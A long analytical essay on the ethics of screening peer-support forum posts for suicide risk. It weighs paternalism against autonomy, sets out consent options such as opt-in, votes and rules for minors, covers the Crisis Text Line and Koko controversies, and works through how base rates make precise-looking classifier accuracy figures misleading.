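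In *Kantian paternalism and suicide intervention*, Cholbi develops a version of this view, in which others may interfere only if they have a reasonable chance of stopping a person whose distorted reasoning is leading them to act against their own goals. Ordinary bad decisions don't meet this condition. Depression often distorts reasoning in this way, because it fixes attention on present suffering and makes it hard to imagine what one would want later. Cholbi cites estimates that 70 to 95 percent of suicidal people have a mental illness, but warns that the figure is partly circular, since suicidal thoughts count towards some of the diagnoses. Cholbi concludes that interference is usually permissible, unless there is reason to think otherwise.

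Kennedy and Ramirez, in *Suicide, Social Media, and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Suicide*, are much less willing to assume distortion. They argue that a wish to die can be rational even in someone with a diagnosis. A person who has exhausted every treatment over many years may show the symptoms of depression and still have reasons that others can understand, whether or not they agree. To judge a post, the chapter proposes four tests:

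1. Do the writer's reasons make sense to other people?
2. Does the writer have a realistic picture of their own life and the world?
3. Is the writer lucid, with intelligible emotions and a will that is really their own?
4. Does the post fit the writer's values and most important interests?

Kennedy and Ramirez call it "equally probable" that wishes to die are rational, but give no figures. If Cholbi's estimates are roughly right, competent wishes are probably a minority. They still matter, because a system that treats every wish to die as a symptom will override people who have thought their decision through.

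### Whether software can tell the difference

A text classifier, software that sorts posts into categories, would do badly on these tests. Kennedy and Ramirez use Facebook's system as their example. Facebook trained it on posts that users had reported and human reviewers had then labeled as real expressions of suicidal thoughts or not. For privacy reasons, the company left out information tied to individual users, so the software could not check a post against the writer's values.

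Software that read a member's whole history could do better on the fourth test, but an operator who used it to respect the member's autonomy would have to sacrifice some of the member's privacy. Even a full history might not show whether the member is lucid at that moment. A moderator can ask, though the member may not answer honestly.

Kennedy and Ramirez also object that the labels contain a moral judgement. Whoever builds the software has to decide what counts as a dangerous wish to die, and people disagree about that. Kennedy and Ramirez cite a study in which South Korean students tended to think suicide was predictable but also thought that people have no right to prevent it. Software trained mostly on American posts would impose one answer on everybody.

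Their conclusion that algorithmic suicide prevention is largely unethical goes too far for peer-support communities. Software can flag a post for a moderator to read without settling whether the writer's wish to die is competent. At Supportiv, for instance, an alert leads to a question for the member. The objection is much stronger when software triggers an intervention by itself, or when a moderator acts on the flag without speaking to the member. A person can offer help without thinking that the other must accept it, so an optional list of helplines needn't assume that the wish is irrational, as Kennedy and Ramirez argue it does.

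### The reply that the dead can't reconsider

The main reply to all these arguments is that preventing a suicide leaves the person able to change their mind later. A member may be furious if a moderator wrongly calls an ambulance, but they will still be alive and able to complain. Cholbi's chapter supports this reply by arguing that the harm of suicide is severe, irreversible and often imminent, which makes the case for interfering stronger than it is with overeating.

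This reply is strong when somebody is about to die, but it doesn't justify a general policy of rescue. Cholbi explains why in *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (Blog of the APA, 2025), which sets three conditions that an intervention must meet.

Comparing an unwanted rescue with a death makes sense only if the person is likely to attempt suicide. Most people with suicidal thoughts would not have died, so for them an unwanted rescue should be compared with no rescue.

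The intervention must also work, and work better than one the person accepts. Cholbi argues that people benefit more from help they agree to, and cites an analysis of over 1,100 trials that found the most common treatments did not significantly reduce suicide attempts or deaths. That finding weakens the case for forcing treatment on anyone, but it is also a problem for Cholbi's argument because it casts doubt on the treatments people choose.

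Finally, the intervention must make the person's life better as a whole. People can lose work and relationships through forced hospitalisation and be left traumatised, so being alive to reconsider doesn't guarantee that they will want to live. Some of the harm may be as permanent as suicide, for instance if the police kill the person they came to help.

The reply would also justify holding someone indefinitely, since a person who could reconsider tomorrow could also reconsider next year. Soft paternalism avoids this problem by allowing interference only while there is real doubt about whether the person is choosing freely. It permits an emergency call when a member seems to be in the middle of an attempt and nobody can reach them, but gives little support to sending the police because a member has written about wanting to die.

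### Members the view fits worst

The argument from autonomy is weakest for children, whom Mill explicitly excludes from his rule. The Alternatives to Suicide groups that Toivo Center helps run in Connecticut admit only adults, so a forum like ReachOut's, which is open to 14-year-olds, could not simply adopt their rules. Yet young people can also lose the most from a rescue. Trans Lifeline often hears from young callers whom another line had subjected to rescue, many of whom had not told their families that they were trans. For a minor, the better question may be which adult to involve, and that won't always be a parent.

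People who are acutely confused, whether from drink, delirium or psychosis, are also a poor fit. Mead and Hilton would disagree. They describe Chris Crocker, a young man with a history of psychosis who went through a crisis at a peer-run respite house. He stayed awake for four days talking to people, and left after nine days without forced treatment or more medication. But Crocker had agreed a plan beforehand, and his peers were with him in person. Forum members can't sit up with a stranger for four days, and they often can't tell whether an incoherent reply is a joke, the result of drinking or a sign of an emergency.

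Some members would want to be rescued but can't ask. Trans Lifeline will call an ambulance if a caller asks for one, but this doesn't help someone who changes their mind after losing the ability to type. Under a strict rule against unrequested rescue, that person's silence counts as a refusal.

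## The case for screening only with the community's agreement

The third position, which comes from Ruch, is that operators should ask members for their agreement before screening. Otherwise, operators have to guess what a member's silence means. Those who screen by default take it as permission, while those who follow a strict rule against unrequested rescue take it as refusal. Ruch wrote that any screening system should be "acceptable and welcomed by the given community".

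Ruch did not explain how a community would show that it welcomes a system. "Acceptable" is a weak standard, since members may put up with software they dislike, while "welcomed" suggests that they want it. Both words apply to the community as a whole, so a system could presumably meet either standard even if some members objected. Ruch did not say how many may object, or whether people who only read the forum get a say.

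A community's agreement, meaning its members' informed acceptance of a screening system, can cover only screening within that community. Almost none of the people Ruch's software assessed in its final test had ever posted in r/SuicideWatch, so that forum's members could not have agreed on their behalf.

An operator could seek agreement through terms of service, individual opt-in, a vote, member representatives, or a trial period with a right to withdraw. All of these methods are problematic for newcomers in crisis who have read nothing about the policy, members in the minority who opposed screening, and anyone under 18.

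### Terms of service

Most operators already have terms of service, but hardly anyone reads them. Crisis Text Line, an American service whose volunteers text with people in crisis, relied on such terms when it shared anonymised conversations with researchers. *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (Eysenbach, 2025) quotes Danah Boyd, who had chaired the service's board. Boyd admitted that although the terms could permit research by contract, people in crisis "were not consenting to be studied".

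Under its terms, an operator can also change how it uses people's data. Reierson (2024), a former volunteer, reports in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* that the service's website promised in 2016 never to share the data for commercial use, but that the promise had disappeared by July 2017. In January 2018 the service licensed its anonymised conversations to Loris.ai, a for-profit company that had the same chief executive and planned to build customer-service software with them. Public anger ended the arrangement within days of a news report in January 2022, but the terms had given the service broad control over the data.

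In *Authors' Reply*, Pisani (2025) conceded on behalf of the academics who had advised on the research programme that the terms could have been simpler. Pisani's main defence was that a university ethics board had to review every research project. That requirement protects research, but no university board had to approve the deal with Loris.ai. Pisani also wrote that nobody on the service's data advisory board had known about the company.

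Accepting a forum's terms of service is poor evidence that members have agreed to screening. Terms that allow moderators to send a list of helplines this year might allow them to give a member's IP address to the police next year, and a newcomer in crisis will click through either version. A member who objects can only leave, and a 14-year-old accepts the terms in the same way as an adult. Terms of service are still useful for publishing an agreement that the community has reached by other means.

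### Opting in

An opt-in system analyses a member's posts only after that member agrees. The member first learns what the software does, what it is likely to find and what may follow. They could then choose to share the results with their doctor or have alerts sent to friends or relatives. This solves the problem of the outvoted minority, because each member decides only for themselves.

Prothro, in *Social Media Suicide Watch Privacy vs. Beneficence*, proposes a looser version. Software would scan public posts and alert the writer first, offering a helpline, the emergency services or a trusted person of the writer's choice. It would tell a psychiatrist or guardian only if the writer had already agreed. This would avoid the main mistake of Samaritans Radar, a 2014 app that alerted other people without asking the writer. But Prothro's software would still scan everyone's public posts, so members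 would be agreeing to disclosure but not to screening.

Even with a true opt-in, those at greatest risk may be the least likely to join. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)*, propose finding and contacting suicidal people on Chinese social media for much the same reason. A forum of 1,000 members might have 100 at risk. If only 20 percent of those 100 opted in, compared with 40 percent of the other members, software that made no mistakes would still find only 20 of the 100.

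The bias could also run the other way, since someone who has survived an attempt may see more point in screening than someone who has never been suicidal. Nobody seems to have measured this on a forum, so an operator shouldn't assume that results from volunteers apply to everyone else.

Newcomers are a harder problem because an opt-in system leaves them unscreened until they agree to screening. The forum can ask for their agreement in two plain sentences at sign-up and let them answer later. Until they answer, they depend on somebody noticing their posts, as they would on a forum without screening software.

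### Votes, representatives and trial periods

A vote comes closest to what Ruch seems to have meant by "welcomed", but it would leave out many people. Most of a forum's users are silent readers, who might not take part. People who have already left can't vote, and newcomers arrive after the decision has been made. Newcomers to any club accept rules they didn't vote on, but they usually have time to read them first.

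If a community votes for screening, the outvoted minority may be large. *Perceived Utility and Characterization of Personal Google Search Histories* reports the views of 59 people who had attempted suicide on using search histories to detect risk. Forty thought it could be useful, but 34 worried about accuracy, particularly false positives and their consequences, and 19 worried about privacy. One participant had no problem with the idea if it worked properly, but didn't want a SWAT team at the door. In a forum made up of these people, a majority might well vote for screening despite the privacy concerns of about a third of the members.

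Whether a majority vote is fair depends on what it authorises. Members share their moderators' time, so a majority can reasonably decide to have software sort the moderators' queue. It has much less right to decide that police may visit another member's home. A sensible rule would let the community vote on interventions that stay inside the forum, such as private messages and lists of helplines, and require each member's own consent before anyone contacts a relative or, except in an immediate emergency, the police.

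Unlike a mass vote, a small panel of member representatives allows time to ask how often the software is wrong and what happened to the people it flagged. But the volunteers will probably be established members who are doing fairly well, so they may not think like someone who joined an hour ago in despair. They also need access to information. Crisis Text Line had a committee of respected outside experts, but they couldn't help with one deal because nobody told them about it.

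A trial period would let members judge screening by experience. The forum might run the software for three months, publish what happened and then vote on whether to keep it. Anyone could withdraw at any time and have their risk scores deleted. Eysenbach lists ways for people to withdraw their data among recent recommendations for mental health research. But withdrawing does little for a member the police have already visited, or for a newcomer who doesn't know about the trial. The trial should therefore start with interventions that members can ignore.

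### Members under 18

Consent for children usually comes from a parent. On a peer-support forum this could defeat the purpose, because a consent form would involve a caregiver before the teenager had posted anything. Letting teenagers consent alone avoids that, but it leaves a 14-year-old to judge a system that many adults wouldn't understand.

Reierson points out that research on children has stricter rules than research on adults, and complains that the academics who advised Crisis Text Line said little about them. Pisani answers that ethics boards look specifically at how minors are protected. Neither point helps much when a forum's operator runs screening software as an ordinary feature and never calls it research.

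*Social Structure and Depression in TrevorSpace* describes a survey-based study of TrevorSpace, a social network for young LGBT people. The researchers asked respondents to read a letter about risks and benefits, and then treated completing the survey as consent. Respondents could withdraw by closing the browser. This procedure is reasonable for a survey, but the researchers excluded anyone who reported suicidal ideation, and the Trevor Project, a charity for these young people, gave those respondents immediate care. The study therefore does not show how to get agreement from the young people a screening system is meant to find.

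A better approach might be to let young members choose the adult, much as participants in the Affinity trial named their own emergency contacts. A forum could ask a 15-year-old to name a school counsellor, an aunt or a parent, and explain when a moderator would phone that person. Younger members could also have their own representatives, since adults on a mixed forum might vote for rules that suit adults. The forum should ask again when a member turns 18.

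Some duties to protect children will apply whatever a young member agrees to. The forum should say so at the start rather than promise secrecy it can't keep.

### Communication, consent and controls

*Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty* (McKernan, Clayton and Walsh, 2018) recommends steps hospitals should take before using AI to predict suicide risk from medical records, grouped under communication, consent and controls. A forum would have to adapt these steps, and the right-hand column shows one way.

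| Requirement | In a hospital | On a forum |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Discuss the system publicly before expanding it, including with people who have been suicidal and with bereaved families. Explain it to people at all levels of literacy. | Moderators publish a one-page explanation and hold an open discussion for a month before the software starts. |
| Consent | Tell patients that the software can be wrong, reads sensitive information and may trigger action without a clinician. Let them opt out. Ask again every year. | Members see the same warnings when they join and can turn screening off without losing access. The forum asks again every year and whenever it adds an intervention. |
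| Controls | Set up an oversight panel with several kinds of expertise. Log the software's successes and failures, and let clinicians correct it. | A panel of members and outside experts reviews every emergency call, publishes the number of wrong flags and can switch the software off. |

The yearly renewal is particularly useful on a forum, where a vote from three years ago may mostly reflect the opinions of people who have since left. McKernan and colleagues also want hospitals to decide in advance what share of at-risk patients to monitor, because even the top 1 percent in a large hospital system can mean thousands of people. Forums have the same problem on a smaller scale, and members need to know how many flags the moderators can answer before they can sensibly agree to screening.

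McKernan and colleagues recommend an opt-out, so the software monitors anyone who doesn't object. This is closer to default screening than to Ruch's condition. It is easier to defend in a hospital, where staff can explain the system face to face. McKernan and colleagues also reserve the opt-out for patients with "decisional capacity", the ability to understand and make the choice, which moderators can't assess in a stranger with a pseudonym. An opt-out on a forum is also never complete, because other members can still report the person who opted out.

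All this takes work, and the eight moderators of r/SuicideWatch, who already run a community of half a million, would struggle to run an oversight panel too. A commercial service like Supportiv has less excuse for not running one.

### Ethical review and a duty of loyalty

Members can agree to a system and still be unable to check whether the operator runs it in their interest. Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues (2021) examine this problem in Facebook's system in *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems*. They argue that a platform that screens for suicide risk and acts on the results behaves like a healthcare provider, and arguably runs a large medical study, without the duties of either. They want an ethics review, aided by a panel of impartial outside experts, before the platform collects any sensitive data, and then explicit informed consent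 from users.

They also suggest treating platforms as fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or trustee, must put another person's interests first. They borrow the idea of an "information fiduciary" from the legal scholar Jack Balkin and describe three duties:

- Care means acting competently, which might require an independent test of whether the software is safe and works.
- Loyalty means serving the user's interests and avoiding conflicts with the operator's own.
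- Confidentiality means not disclosing what the user has revealed without consent, unless the user seems to be a danger to themselves or others.

The exception to confidentiality covers most of the disputed cases, because a member whom software has flagged for suicide risk may seem to be a danger to themselves. The duty of loyalty also leaves the dispute open. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called the fiduciary idea intuitive but asked who gets to decide what is in people's best interest. The question is self-serving, but it is a good one. A supporter of default screening would say that loyalty requires an operator to watch over its members, while Trans Lifeline would say that it forbids calling the police on them without consent.

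A duty of loyalty is more useful against conflicts of interest. It would count against an operator that called the police mainly to protect itself from lawsuits, or that sold data about members' worst moments to a software company. It also fits well with a community agreement, because the members would decide what serves them and the operator would have a duty to follow their decision.

Prior review has drawbacks too. In *Ethical issues and practical barriers in internet-based suicide prevention research*, Bailey, Mühlmann and colleagues (2020) examined 18 studies of online help for suicidal people and surveyed 15 investigators. Half of the investigators had had trouble getting ethics approval, although none had seen an adverse event they attributed to their intervention. Strict safety rules can also exclude people who prefer to stay anonymous, and these may be the people most likely to use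 online help.

The two aims can be compatible. One of the 18 studies tested an Australian self-help programme that prompted participants with high risk scores to contact a call-back service. Those who hadn't within two days got a reminder, and the researchers asked the service to contact them. Participants could decline to give contact details, in which case nobody took further action. A peer-support forum could offer its members the same terms.

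### The Koko dispute

Koko is a non-profit that runs a peer-support service, where people anonymously ask for and give advice, and supplies crisis software to social platforms. The argument about consent at Koko began in January 2023, when its co-founder, Rob Morris, revealed that Koko had briefly used the language model GPT-3 to help write replies to users. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reported that Koko had not informed the recipients. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Morris later said the messages had carried a note saying they were written with "Koko Bot".

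Morris maintained that Koko had only offered suggestions to its human helpers, and had dropped the feature because it felt inauthentic. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology, Morris also told a reporter that the work was exempt from informed consent law and that everyone has to consent before using the service. Critics replied that agreeing to use a service is different from agreeing to an experiment.

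Journalists then found a more serious case. In August and September 2022, Koko's software searched partner platforms for more than a thousand crisis-related terms. It directed people who used them to Koko's own site, where a privacy policy and terms of service mentioned that Koko might use their data for research. A chatbot asked what they were struggling with. If the answer suggested that they were at risk, Koko randomly gave them either a crisis hotline number or a one-minute exercise. The exercise included pictures of cats and questions about triggers and ways of coping, and ended with a safety plan and information about how to reach a hotline.

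*Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, which had 374 participants aged 18 to 25. Those who did the exercise reported a larger fall in hopelessness ten minutes later. Morris, one of the paper's four authors, had also written up an earlier Koko trial with Jaroszewski and Nock, *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, which assigned users of the Koko app at random.

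Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called the newer trial "completely, horribly unethical" because it tested an unproven intervention on people who might be suicidal. Eric Perakslis of the Duke Clinical Research Institute added that Koko had collected details such as age and gender identity, which might help identify participants, and asked what had happened to them after the ten-minute follow-up. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, also thought the research was unethical, but noted in *'Horribly Unethical': Startup Experimented on Suicidal Teens on Social Media With Chatbot* that nobody has really established ethical protocols for developing products like this.

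Jessica Schleider, a co-author at Stony Brook University, defended the trial by saying that Koko's staff had designed it and recruited the participants, while the university team only analysed anonymised data. The university's ethics board had therefore classed the team's work as "not human subjects research". Speaking for Koko, Morris argued that asking for further consent at that moment would have driven many people away and kept them from getting help. He declined to say whether the participants had meaningfully consented.

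Schleider's defence may well be correct under the rules, but if so, the rules have a gap, because they gave the university's board no reason to review the part of the trial that users went through. Morris's defence is better than it sounds, because both groups got at least the hotline information that platforms normally provide. It was also worth testing whether young people use hotlines that software shows them automatically, since few researchers had checked. But Koko didn't show that a plain sentence about the experiment would have driven people away, though it runs randomised trials and was well placed to test this.

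A forum could avoid much of this conflict by asking its members months before a trial. It could tell them that some of them would get different versions of a crisis message, let them decline, and have their representatives approve the design. Koko couldn't easily have done this, because its participants came from several platforms and had no shared community that could agree for them.

### Objections from both sides

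Supporters of default screening object that a forum might spend months discussing and voting while members who want to die go on posting. Moderators can still read and reply to posts during those months, which partly answers the objection. Once members have agreed on rules, moderators may also act faster in an emergency, because they won't have to work out whether they're allowed to call someone.

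No agreement will foresee every emergency, and a newcomer in the middle of an attempt will not have agreed to anything. Eysenbach accepts that informed consent isn't always possible and gives emergency care as an example. That example supports calling an ambulance for the newcomer, but it is much weaker support for default screening, because treating an unconscious stranger without consent doesn't give doctors permission to read everyone's medical records in case somebody collapses.

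Opponents of screening object that people in distress can't give meaningful consent. Someone desperate for a reply may agree to anything, or believe that help depends on agreeing. Reierson thinks people who contact a crisis service are probably unable to protect their own interests at that moment. This is a strong objection to asking for broad permission during a crisis. But distress also makes a refusal less meaningful, so opponents who rely on this argument can't treat every refusal during a crisis as final.

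Many members join a peer-support community because they are in crisis, so if a forum asks for their agreement when they join, their first answer will nearly always be weak. The forum could treat that answer as provisional, letting it cover only a moderator's message or a list of helplines, and ask about anything more serious a week later, when they may be calmer. Some members won't come back to answer, and the moderators may never learn whether they felt better or worse.

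## How often suicide-risk flags are wrong

Ruch reported 90 percent accuracy, but only about three in a hundred people flagged in the test were at risk, because at-risk users were so rare. This matters to members deciding whether to accept screening, since developers tend to answer questions about mistakes with an accuracy figure. Many readers would take 90 percent accuracy to mean that nine in ten flagged people are at risk.

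### Precision and the base rate

Software can wrongly flag someone who is not at risk, which is a false positive, or miss someone who is, which is a false negative. Its sensitivity is the share of at-risk people it flags. Its specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it leaves unflagged. A moderator looking at a flag needs a different number, the chance that this particular member is at risk. That number is the precision, the share of flagged people who really are at risk, and it depends on the base rate, the share of the whole screened group who are at risk:

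precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The share of flags that are correct is the number of people flagged correctly divided by the total number flagged. When only a few people are at risk, false positives can easily outnumber correct flags, because even a small error rate applies to nearly everyone screened.

### Ruch's 90 percent

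Ruch's final test covered 283,638 Reddit users, of whom 1,002 had posted in r/SuicideWatch. The software had to pick them out.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Had posted in r/SuicideWatch | 878 | 124 |
| Had not | 28,039 | 254,597 |

The software flagged 28,917 people and was right about 878 of them, a precision of 3 percent, or 32 wrong flags for every correct one. Precision was this low despite a sensitivity of 88 percent and a specificity of 90 percent because the base rate was only 0.35 percent. The overall accuracy was 90 percent, mostly because there were so many users whom the software correctly did not flag. A program that flagged nobody would have had an accuracy of 99.6 percent.

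The paper nevertheless reports a precision of 89 percent. It doesn't show the calculation, but the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of 90 percent if half the users had posted in r/SuicideWatch. Ruch trained the software on groups of roughly similar size, and the reported precision seems to be based on a similar balance in the test. The paper's "10% false-positives" is the share of users who hadn't posted in r/SuicideWatch but were flagged, not the share of flags that were wrong, which was 97 percent.

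Users the software flagged were more than eight times as likely as the average user to have posted in r/SuicideWatch, and only about one in 2,000 unflagged users had. The flags might help a researcher study where suicidal people spend time online. But a moderator who acted on them would have to write to nearly 29,000 people to reach the 878 who had posted in r/SuicideWatch.

### What Ruch's software was predicting

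Some people also post in r/SuicideWatch because they are frightened for a friend, not because they are suicidal themselves. Ruch cites an unpublished manuscript, which Ruch co-wrote, in which a physician specialising in psychiatry saw no significant evidence of suicidality in an estimated 22 percent of the forum's posters. If the same share applies to the 878 correct flags, about 685 of those users were suicidal, and the precision falls to 2.4 percent.

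Errors in the label can also make the software look worse than it was. Some of the 28,039 users may have been suicidal but never posted about it, or posted from a throwaway account with no known link to their main one. Nobody knows how many there were, but even if it was one in ten, the precision would be only about 12 percent.

Ruch's software may also have partly recognised people who had already posted in r/SuicideWatch, rather than predicting who would. A fair test would remove people's r/SuicideWatch posts before the software analysed the rest of their activity, and Ruch describes no such step. The language model learned from all the text posts in the main sample, and Ruch then scored each author by comparing all their posts with r/SuicideWatch, apparently including posts they had made there. The network model followed links between users and the forums they had posted in, including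 r/SuicideWatch. This may not have helped the software much, since one post hardly changes an average over many, and the network data alone gave an accuracy of only 69 percent. But it makes 88 percent a generous estimate of the sensitivity.

*Reading Between the Signs* (Blum, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could predict which users would disclose suicidal thoughts or behaviour on the forum of De Kindertelefoon, a Dutch helpline for adolescents. The software was given only what each user had written before any such disclosure. Of 7,540 users, 284 went on to disclose. The software flagged 71 percent of them, but only 10 percent of all the users it flagged went on to disclose.

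Those results imply a specificity of about 75 percent, so the software would flag roughly 2,000 young people, more than a quarter of the forum's users, to find about 200. Blum and colleagues accept this because they think missing someone is far worse than checking a false alarm. That is reasonable if a flag leads only to a check, but they also warn that wrongly flagged people may face stigma, anxiety and violations of privacy.

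A flag may also give little warning. For 23 percent of the users who disclosed, the post or reply that counted most towards the prediction came less than a day before the disclosure. In such cases, a moderator might learn of the risk only a few hours before the young person disclosed it.

### Koko's classifier at different base rates

Koko's software had the easier task of detecting whether a post itself suggested a crisis, meaning possible serious and imminent physical harm, whether from the writer or from an abuser. Jaroszewski and colleagues report its results on about 10,000 posts that trained people had labelled. It found 64 percent of the crisis posts and correctly left 98 percent of the others unflagged. Of the posts it flagged, 90 percent were crisis posts.

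That last figure holds only where crisis posts are about as common as they were in the labelled sample. The reported rates imply that they made up about a fifth of that sample. The table illustrates how the figure would change at other base rates. Its values are calculated, not measured, and assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| Base rate | Precision at Koko's rates | Precision at Ruch's rates | Precision at Blum and colleagues' rates |
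|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 1% | 24% | 8% | 3% |
| 5% | 63% | 32% | 13% |
| 20% | 89% | 69% | 42% |
| 50% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

The columns don't rank the three programs, because each program looked for different things. But in every column, the flags go from mostly wrong to mostly right, or nearly so, as the share of people in crisis rises, even though the software stays the same. This is an advantage for peer-support communities, since a forum where one member in five is in crisis can get useful flags from a program that would be useless on a general social network. It also counts heavily against the proposal on the effective altruists' site to search everyone's public posts for suicidal intent.

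Even on the labelled sample, Koko's software missed more than a third of the crisis posts. An operator could catch more of them by having the software flag posts at a lower level of confidence, but this would also produce more false positives.

### What flagged users said about their flags

Unusually, Koko asked the people it flagged whether the flag was right. In the 2017 trial, 29,304 users posted, and the system classed 1,580 of them as being in crisis. It immediately sent each of them a message that let them report a mistake. About two-thirds (65.5 percent) agreed that they were in crisis, 281 said the system had misclassified them, and 264 said they had written about someone else.

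If these answers are accurate, about one flag in three was wrong about the person who received it. Jaroszewski and colleagues had expected about one in ten, based on the labelled sample. The formula gives roughly the same difference. If software with Koko's sensitivity and specificity flags 5.4 percent of posters, then about 5.5 percent of all posters are really in crisis and about 65 percent of the flags are correct. The close match with the users' answers may be luck, because the calculation leaves out human review. Three trained moderators reviewed each post for which the software's confidence was 95 percent or lower, usually within two minutes.

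Some of the denials were probably inaccurate, as Jaroszewski and colleagues infer. When Koko followed up, typically about 11 hours later, 40.7 percent of respondents who had reported a mistake said they had used a crisis service, as did 47.8 percent of those who had said the crisis was someone else's. Someone who fears a police visit, or who wants to manage alone, may find it easiest to say that the software was wrong.

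That inference is fair for the first group but weaker for the second, because someone worried about a friend might well contact a helpline on the friend's behalf. Only 41 percent of all flagged users answered the follow-up, and people who had tried a service may have been more willing to reply. The true share of wrong flags is probably between one in ten and one in three.

Koko's flags also picked up crises other than suicide risk. Of the users who agreed they were in crisis, 52.6 percent named suicidal thoughts as their main concern, and others named self-injury, an eating disorder or abuse. So only about a third of all flagged users said suicidal thoughts were their main concern, though some of the rest probably had them too. An operator that treated every Koko flag as a suicide alert would be wrong about the main concern of most people it contacted.

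### Grading how serious a post is

In a community like r/SuicideWatch, a flag for suicidal content would cover most of the posts and tell moderators very little. They need to know which posts are most serious. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested how well software can judge this. They collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch in May 2026, and Kim, a psychiatrist, sorted them into four levels:

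1. Indicator: the post mentions suicide but gives no sign that the writer is at risk.
2. Ideation: the writer has passive suicidal thoughts or is in serious distress.
3. Behavior: the writer has active thoughts, with signs such as planning or urgency.
4. Attempt: the post describes an attempt, past or imminent, or another immediate danger.

The researchers scored the software with F1, the F-measure that Milne and colleagues used at ReachOut. Its formula is:

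F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

An F1 score is high only when precision and sensitivity are both high. A program that flags only the most obvious cases scores badly, and so does one that flags everyone, unless real cases are common. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each risk level, so a rare level counts as much as a common one.

OpenAI offers developers a moderation tool that scores text for self-harm content. It scored 0.860 at separating the two higher risk levels from the two lower ones, but its macro F1 across all four was only 0.395. It rated far too many posts as attempts, including 69 of the 123 at the behavior level and 21 of the 54 at the ideation level. A forum that called an ambulance for every post the tool rated as an attempt would send one to many people who were passively wishing to be dead.

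The tool's 0.860 is not much higher than the 0.79 that a program would have scored by calling every post high-risk, since nearly two-thirds of the posts belonged in the two higher levels. The tool was not built to grade risk, so Krishnan and colleagues converted its scores into four levels with cut-offs they chose by hand. Better cut-offs might have improved its result.

General-purpose language models did better with instructions Kim wrote, which define each level and explain what a clinician looks for. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, reached a macro F1 of 0.562. Bigger models did no better with the same instructions. Haiku still gave 41 percent of posts the wrong level, though it was rarely off by more than one. Every method did worst on passive ideation, where the highest F1 was 0.324. A short description of hopelessness may not contain enough information to distinguish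 a wish to be dead from ordinary despair.

All of these scores measure agreement with one psychiatrist, Kim. Two other psychiatrists independently graded 20 of the posts and never differed from Kim by more than one level, which suggests that other clinicians can follow the scheme. Only Kim labelled the other 496. Kim also wrote both the definitions and the instructions that helped the language models, so the models may have done well partly because they had a guide to Kim's opinions. Kim wrote the instructions before labelling any posts, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

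Another clinician could reasonably have drawn up a different scale. Kim's top level includes posts that describe a past attempt, but HealthUnlocked's guide for moderators classes past mentions of suicide as low risk, so the same post could be rated highest on one scale and lowest on the other.

The benchmark can't give a precision for a working forum either, because all the posts came from r/SuicideWatch and the researchers deliberately collected more posts at the scarcer risk levels. They also tested 405 single sentences written by a clinician, many of which expressed ordinary feelings unrelated to suicide. On these, the moderation tool's score for separating high from low risk fell to between 0.40 and 0.43 because it rated too many low-risk statements as serious. This is worrying for any forum where people also discuss everyday problems, such as a bad day at work.

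### Agreeing with a label is not predicting an attempt

Krishnan and colleagues say they have no data on what happened to the people who wrote the posts. The same is true of most of the results above, which measure something other than suicide attempts. Ruch's software was designed to identify people who post in a certain forum, Blum and colleagues' software predicted a disclosure, and Koko's matched the opinions of trained readers.

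The labels are uncertain even as descriptions of what someone wrote. Blum and colleagues had annotators check 707 Kindertelefoon posts that users had tagged with terms such as "suicidal thoughts". In 138 of them, about a fifth, the annotators found no suicidal thoughts or behaviour on the writer's part. This is close to Ruch's unpublished estimate of 22 percent and makes it more believable. The two annotators also disagreed about a fair number of the first 100 posts until they met to discuss them.

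Only about one in six American adults with serious thoughts of suicide makes an attempt in the same year. Even software that identified those thoughts perfectly would therefore have a precision of about 17 percent in predicting attempts that year. Its precision would be far lower in predicting attempts that night, which is what a moderator needs to know when deciding whether to call an ambulance.

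Researchers have tried to predict suicide and self-harm directly, mostly from medical records. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. In the studies that followed groups of people over time, the software had good specificity, about 95 percent, but it missed more than half of those who later died by suicide or needed hospital treatment for self-harm. Of the people it flagged, about 6 percent died by suicide and about 17 percent were treated in hospital for self-harm. The reviewers conclude that the software is too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and no better than the questionnaires clinicians have used for decades.

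They also explain why individual studies often look much better. In a case-control study, researchers compare people who harmed themselves with people who didn't, often in equal numbers. Equal numbers set the base rate at 50 percent, so the precision comes out high regardless of how the software would perform in a clinic. Ruch's 89 percent seems to reflect the same mistake, made in a different way.

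Spittal and colleagues illustrate the effect with software that flags at-risk people ten times as often as everyone else, which is slightly better than they found in practice. Among people recently in hospital for self-harm, 16 percent harm themselves again within a year, so about two-thirds of the flags would be right. Among people who have just left a psychiatric ward, 0.5 percent die by suicide within a year, so about 5 percent of flags for suicide would be right. In the general population, one flag in a thousand would be right.

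Flags have lower precision over shorter periods, such as the hours moderators usually have to think about, because fewer people come to harm in that time. After discharge from a psychiatric hospital, 6.5 percent of patients harm themselves within a year and 2.1 percent within four weeks.

This evidence doesn't apply directly to forums. A post written at two in the morning may reveal something that no medical record contains, and software that reads posts might forecast the next few hours better than software that reads records can forecast a year. Most of the studies were also weak, and the reviewers judged only three of the 53 to be at low risk of bias. But weak studies in this field tend to make prediction look more accurate than it is. An operator that claims its software can predict suicide attempts should have to support that claim with data on attempts.

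### Whether some groups get more wrong flags

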